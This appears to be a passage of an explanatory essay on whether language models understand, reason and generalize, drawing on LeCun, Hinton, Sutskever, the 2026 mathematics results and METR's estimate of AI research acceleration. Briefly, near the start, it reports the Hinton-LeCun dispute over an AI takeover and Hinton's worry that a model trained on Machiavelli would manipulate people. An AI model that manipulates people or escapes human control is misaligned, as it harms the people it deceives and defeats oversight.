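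In an exchange that Marcus dates to 25 November, Hinton asked LeCun whether he thought language models understand what they say. Hinton himself thought they do. According to the Hugging Face collection, when LeCun reposted his answer, he described it as a list of what current designs still lacked to reach even a cat's intelligence, namely world models and the ability to plan and reason.

Hinton and LeCun were also arguing about the risk of an AI takeover. Hinton wrote that by calling the risk minuscule, LeCun was giving almost no weight to the opinions of equally qualified experts. According to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, LeCun answered that those experts' assumptions were wrong. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus identified that week's two main issues as whether deep learning understands anything and how to regulate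 AI. He thought LeCun was right about the first and had no plausible argument about the second.

Marcus's split verdict makes sense, because LeCun has two reasons for being calm about AI. He thinks current models can't plan, and so can't plan a takeover. He also expects that future systems, including superhuman ones, will be able to plan but will remain under human control, pursuing objectives that people give them within guardrails. Evidence that models reason undermines the first reason but doesn't affect the second. Hinton thinks understanding makes the danger more urgent, because a system that has learned from every novel and from Machiavelli will be good at manipulating people.

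By December 2025 the dispute over the word "understand" had narrowed. That month LeCun debated Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a group working on Google's Gemini models, in Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025). When the moderator asked whether the models understand meaning, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*. LeCun considered their understanding superficial because it is not grounded in physical reality. The Decoder reported that he still regarded language models as a dead end on the path to human-like intelligence. He bases this view on how the models generate text, what they learn from, and whether they can predict the results of actions.

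### Compounding errors

LeCun's simplest argument is about producing text one token at a time. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, with no way back. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.01, the chance that an answer stays correct is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Better models only delay the problem until answers get longer. If e is 0.0001, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 90% of the time, but one of 100,000 tokens almost never does. LeCun therefore wanted developers to replace token prediction with planning.

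The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions that errors are independent and evenly spread are both wrong. Most tokens are nearly certain given the ones before them, and the risk is concentrated in a few hard decisions. A 1,000-token solution with ten such decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, is correct about 90% of the time.

More importantly, errors need not be final. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before its answer, can notice that a step was wrong and go back. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability c. In the long run, the share of time it spends on the right track is

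$$\frac{c}{c+e}$$

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.2, that is about 95%, no matter how long the answer is. LeCun's formula is the special case where c is zero.

So it matters how often models catch their own mistakes, and this varies with the task. A model can check a line of algebra by substituting numbers, but it has more trouble noticing that it misread the question, and it may build a consistent argument on the misreading. Some networks hardly recover at all. One that had learned only the shortest taxi routes could not find a valid route after a few detours.

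In late 2023, LeCun wrote that language models go "directly from prompt to answer" without reasoning. That was a fair description of how most people used them then, but it stopped being true of the leading models after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the Big Technology Podcast, LeCun explained that he sees reasoning as a search through possible answers, which developers have to add to language models. He may be right, but then his argument from compounding errors applies to a language model without that search, not to the systems people now use.

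### Text and the senses

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information. In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. By that estimate, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text.

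LeCun had changed the comparison by the time of his debate with Brown. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he now gave the models 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and the child only 2 million bytes a second. That makes the child's total about 10¹⁴ bytes as well, so the gap disappears. Even this total may overstate what the child takes in, because one moment of looking at a kitchen is much like the next. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, which checks his earlier figures, adds that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower than the number of bytes.

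The argument is stronger without the numbers. People seldom write down how a wet plate slips or how hard to push a drawer, because readers already know, but a child sees and feels such things all day. LeCun points out that models can pass the bar exam, but nobody has a robot that can learn to clean a kitchen or a car that can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager does. In the debate, he predicted that a language model would never be able to clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher.

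People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and reason as well as anyone, which weakens the argument about vision. It does less to weaken the argument about action, because blind people still touch and move things. LeCun also compares visual data only with text, but many current models train on images and video too. And a system that is clumsy with plates might still be able to reason about a contract or an equation, where the relevant facts fit on the page. The argument gives a good reason to expect models to reason badly about some subjects, but it doesn't show that they can't reason.

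### Predicting the results of actions

The objection to take most seriously is the one about planning, which LeCun repeated in a lecture in April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. In symbols, with s for the state and a for the action,

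$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A planner uses f to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then carries out the one that comes closest to its goal. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict what their actions will do, and that this might make them dangerous.

LeCun thinks the remedy requires a different kind of training. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no system can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of what a frame shows, such as how leaves move, is unpredictable. So his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and omits the unpredictable details. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. Despite his "sort of", he has not become more hopeful about language models. At Brown he called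 the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

This is a reasonable design for robots, but it doesn't follow that text prediction can't produce a world model. Text often describes actions and then their results, and a model that predicts what comes after "she dropped the glass" has learned a little of f. The Othello network learned to update an unseen board after each move. But it did not choose its moves to win, and LeCun's objection is about using predictions to decide what to do.

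In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a small example of looking ahead. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of that line, rather than only when it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

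The experiment shows that a system that outputs one token at a time can plan more than one token ahead. The model had chosen the rhyming word first, then chosen the earlier words to lead to it. This is still a modest kind of planning, since a rhyme is only a few words away and nothing in the world reacts to what the model writes.

Agents that write software face something closer to LeCun's problem, but they often avoid it by trial and error. An agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, so it doesn't have to predict the result accurately beforehand. This works when mistakes do little harm and can be undone. LeCun's warning still applies to actions like deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to the wrong account, because the agent would discover the mistake too late to undo it.

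### Mathematics

Brown's best evidence in the debate was that a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new, so the model could not just recall the answers. LeCun did not deny that models can do such things, but he thought their progress was levelling off. The following year's results in mathematics were evidence against this.

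In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangement, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he conjectured. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, again with AI. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

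These results are much stronger evidence of reasoning than the paint riddle. The systems could not have recalled the answers, because no one had found them before. Errors should also compound fastest in a proof, where the steps depend on one another and one uncorrected error can invalidate the whole. The successes would still count as reasoning even if the systems failed many times first, especially on LeCun's view that reasoning is search.

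So systems built on language models do reason. In 2024, LeCun told the *Financial Times*, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that the models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". That claim is no longer tenable for the systems of 2026. His claims about the physical world are unaffected, since mathematical reasoning doesn't require seeing that world. His October 2023 prediction that more size and data would not fix the models' reasoning may have been partly right, because developers also changed how they train the models.

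### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

Sutskever's argument about prediction is about pre-training, but today's reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers adjust it according to how well its results score. These models' achievements therefore cannot show what next-token prediction would accomplish alone.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google tested PaLM, an older model that had received only pre-training, on mathematics problems that a good schoolchild can solve. PaLM solved about 18% of them when its prompt included ordinary examples of questions and answers, and about 57% when its prompt included eight examples that also spelled out the intermediate steps. Next-token prediction had evidently taught PaLM some reasoning, but the model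 needed worked examples to bring it out and still failed on many of the problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the next stage in detail. The researchers gave a pre-trained model problems with checkable answers. They rewarded correct answers and a set format for the work, and provided no worked solutions to imitate. On a demanding American mathematics competition, the model's success rate rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to re-examine its own steps. In the earlier formula, reinforcement learning raised c.

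Google says it used new reinforcement learning techniques for the Gemini version that competed in the 2025 Olympiad. OpenAI says it has trained its reasoning models since o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture very probably had this training too.

Pre-training still matters, because reinforcement learning of this kind can reward only what a model sometimes gets right. DeepSeek's model solved about one competition problem in six before this training began. A network with random connections would have solved none, so the training would have had nothing to build on. Even if Sutskever is right that this later training adds no new knowledge, it makes reasoning models much better at using the knowledge they have.

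## Generalization: Sutskever's 2025 view that models learn worse than people

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at the tasks its developers choose. Whether the improvement carries over to other tasks depends on how well the model generalizes, meaning how well it does on cases unlike those seen in training. In November 2025, in his second long interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem with them. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded in 2024.

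Sutskever complains that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data or practice than a person to acquire a skill. He also says they lack robustness, so a skill they have acquired may fail when the situation changes a little. A learner can have either fault without the other. A chess program might need millions of games to learn to play soundly in any position, and a student might learn a method from one example but misapply it the next day. Patel divided the subject differently, asking why models need so much data and why they are so hard to teach without a score for every exercise, when a young researcher learns just by watching an older one work. He brought up robustness a few minutes later, and Sutskever called people's robustness "staggering".

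### High scores and returning bugs

Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect seemed to lag far behind. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model fixes that one but brings back the first, and the two bugs can alternate indefinitely.

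He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or that the problem may lie in how developers choose the training tasks. In pre-training they use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to train the model on. They want it to score well on tests when they release it, so they take inspiration from those tests, perhaps without meaning to. This would do little harm if models generalized well, because training for a coding test would also make them better at ordinary coding.

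He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

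The comparison explains well why a contest score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's, but it does not show that practice makes anyone narrow. The second student does better later because anyone who excels after 100 hours must be unusually talented, and the first might have had the same career without the extra 9,900 hours. The economic evidence is also ambiguous, since companies take time to reorganize their work around any new technology. The alternating bugs are better evidence, because a competent programmer would notice the repetition.

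### The teenage driver

Sutskever said that a teenager learns to drive in about 10 hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. One explanation is evolution. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with very good starting assumptions about both. Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

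He thinks this explanation fails for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He argued that if people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they probably have "better machine learning, period".

The inference is plausible, but mathematics and coding may draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, that evolution had time to shape. The 10 hours of driving lessons also leave out everything the teenager learned in the previous 16 years, so they are comparable only to the last stage of a model's training.

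Some of the gap remains after this correction. Sutskever earlier estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, so a fifteen-year-old has heard perhaps 200 million. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed about 50,000 times as much. Visual experience can't explain the gap, since blind people also learn language and mathematics. Sutskever said that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", and would not make the mistakes that models make. On this point he sounds closer to Marcus, who credits models with only shallow understanding, than to Hinton.

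### What a value function would add

Sutskever thinks the teenager can learn without a teacher's scores because people have a good value function, a learned estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until then. Training then applies the solution's single score to every step, good or bad.

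A value function V estimates the final score from the state of the work s at step t. The change in the estimate,

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

gives a signal during the task. A chess player who loses a piece might go from a 50% chance of winning to 20%, so δ is −0.3, and the player knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever's other example was a model that spends a thousand steps on one approach to a mathematics problem and then concludes that it is unpromising. With a value function, training can discourage the choice that led there, long before the model has a solution to grade.

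Patel objected that DeepSeek's researchers had suggested such estimates might be hard to learn for long chains of thought. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He suspects that emotions provide some of these estimates in people, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man spoke well and solved puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is weak evidence, because the damage may have impaired more than his emotions.

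Sutskever also said that a model can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. So a value function would improve sample efficiency without necessarily making models as robust as people. It would also have to judge situations unlike those in its training, and if it generalized badly, it would give the teenager the wrong sense of how the drive was going. Sutskever said the human value function is very robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction, but this doesn't explain why it is robust.

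Patel asked how developers should change training so that models learn as well as people. Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He believes that machine learning is missing some principle, and he treats people as proof that the problem can be solved. People do show that a physical system can learn this way, but not that today's computers can do it with a practical amount of computation. Sutskever conceded that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

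### The age of research

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. People tried many ideas in the age of research, and by the age of scaling they had a recipe for predictable improvement, which was to train larger networks with more data and computing power. Companies liked this recipe because it carried little risk, whereas a research team might not come up with a good idea.

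Sutskever said the industry was now "back to the age of research", with much bigger computers. One reason is that the supply of text is finite. Developers have turned to reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power for relatively little learning. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he was certain it would make a difference.

The mathematics of scaling makes this doubt reasonable. In pre-training, the log loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of computing used. OpenAI measured the exponent at about 0.05 in 2020, before developers refined their training methods. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 100⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.79, which is a reduction of about a fifth. But a modest fall in loss can bring large new abilities, as it did between earlier generations of models, so we can't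 infer from the formula how much more capable a model would become.

Sutskever had said much of this in December 2024, at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver, where he accepted an award for a 2014 paper. He told the audience that pre-training as they knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI. When someone asked whether language models generalize beyond their training data, he said that they do to some degree, though probably not as well as people. He added that standards had risen, since researchers once counted a system as generalizing if it could handle a phrase that was not word for word in its data.

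In 2025 Sutskever forecast that a system able to learn as well as people, and then surpass them, would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He described it as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to learn, and who would become a programmer or a doctor by trial and error at work rather than start out able to do every job. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

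Three days after the interview appeared, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported a clarification Sutskever had posted on X. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, but the change was smaller than that. When he told Patel that the methods would "peter out", he also said they would continue to improve. He withdrew the suggestion of a standstill but kept his view that these methods will not produce a human-like learner.

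### Whether this retracts the 2023 argument

In 2023 Sutskever argued that a system that predicts text well enough must understand what produced it. That argument doesn't depend on how much text the system needs, so it could hold for a model that learns very inefficiently. In 2025 he still described pre-training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text".

He had already raised some of his doubts in the 2023 interview, where he told Patel that the current approach would go very far but was quite likely not the final form of AI. He expected data to run out one day, though there was "still lots to go". Asked to imagine that language models had created little economic value by 2030, he said the best explanation would be that they were unreliable and people still had to check every answer. He compared them to a self-driving car that seems to do everything but is still a long way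 from reliable.

Sutskever's confidence has changed more than his theory. In 2023 he insisted twice that such a disappointment was unlikely, but by 2025 he treated unreliability as a fact that needed explaining. He had also said that dedicated training would improve multi-step reasoning, and the mathematics results of 2026 proved him right. But he now worries that this training produces models like the student with 10,000 hours of practice.

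Sutskever's 2025 view that models so far generalize badly weakens one part of his 2023 argument, the claim that a model could predict what someone wiser than anyone in its data would do. The orbit study had already made that claim doubtful. His claim about understanding the people who wrote the text depends much less on good generalization.

### Hinton's comparison of brains and digital networks

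Hinton has drawn almost the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In May 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the models might have a better learning algorithm than people.

A brain has to get as much as possible out of little experience, while a model has to fit a great deal of experience into few connections. A lifetime lasts a little over two billion seconds, so a brain has about 45,000 connections for every second of experience. A model with a trillion connections that trains on 10 trillion tokens has one connection for every ten tokens. A second of life and a token are not equivalent, but the gap between the two ratios is far too large for that to matter. Hinton and Sutskever can both be right, because Hinton judged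 learning by how much knowledge each connection holds, whereas Sutskever judges it by how much skill a learner gets from each example.

Hinton's comparison also suggests that models may need more data than people because they are smaller than brains, which would explain the gap without a missing principle. Experiments give this some support, since larger language models reach a given loss with less text. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a network with many more connections than examples can fit its data in countless ways, most of which fail on new cases. Something has to favor the ways that generalize, and Sutskever's missing principle might be whatever does this in the brain.

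Another advantage of digital networks, according to Hinton, is that identical copies can learn from different data and then combine what they have learned. Patel made a similar point about future AI workers. A thousand copies that each learn slowly could together learn a job faster than one person, though they would use much more data and electricity.

### Few examples and transfer

Hinton also disputed the gap in sample efficiency. He told *MIT Technology Review* that people's apparent advantage disappears when they are compared with a pre-trained model. There is good evidence for this in language. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

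Both learners already knew other languages, so this was a fairer comparison than one between a driving lesson and a whole training run. But the model did not retain what it had learned, because the grammar was only in its context, the text it can consult while it answers, and its connections did not change. The person could come back a month later and build on the earlier lessons. Sutskever wants this kind of continual learning from the AI he compares to a fifteen-year-old, and success on one new task doesn't test it.

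Evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models narrow is mixed, and somewhat more favorable to the method than Sutskever's explanation would predict. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Imitating worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while much of the improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to them. However, the model was small by the standards of the leading companies.

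The 2026 mathematics results show that training can also enable a model to solve problems harder than any it practiced on. They are weaker evidence about transfer between subjects, because proofs have a definite standard of success, which decisions about a company's software often lack.

### The pace of progress in 2026

A year after the interview, current methods were still producing better models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

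The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence behind it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

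Even the low estimates are evidence against a slowdown. They are weaker evidence about generalization, because Sutskever already thought models did well on well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with the research. This fits Sutskever's view that progress now depends on research, though he didn't expect AI to do so much of it. He had told Patel that many copies of one researcher would bring diminishing returns, because a team needs people who think differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no strong diminishing returns so far. If that continues, AI systems might find the missing principle themselves, and 5 years would be a more plausible forecast than 20.

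The economic gap has narrowed too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. This growth makes the disappointment Sutskever imagined in 2023 very unlikely, but it doesn't refute his 2025 forecast, because he said that even companies whose methods had stalled could earn "stupendous revenue".

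Sutskever's forecast allows for both steady improvement and enormous revenue, so it is hard to refute by pointing to either. A better test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job and see whether it improves over several months without its developers retraining it. For comparison, Patel guessed that new researchers at SSI become productive within six months.

### What SSI has shown

SSI has published nothing that would let outsiders judge Sutskever's alternative. In a message to staff and investors that SSI (2025) posted in July 2025, he wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." That November he told Patel the company had made "quite good progress" and had enough computing power to prove its ideas.

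In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply hardware to increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This is consistent with his statement to Patel that proving a new idea takes only moderate computing power, but building the best possible system takes much more. NVIDIA says it invested after seeing some of SSI's closely guarded research, which is a favorable sign, although NVIDIA also sells the hardware SSI will use.

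A month later, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would launch its first language model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation by unnamed experts that the model could change its own connections as it read, a form of continual learning. The launch did not happen, and as of 14 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration since its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).
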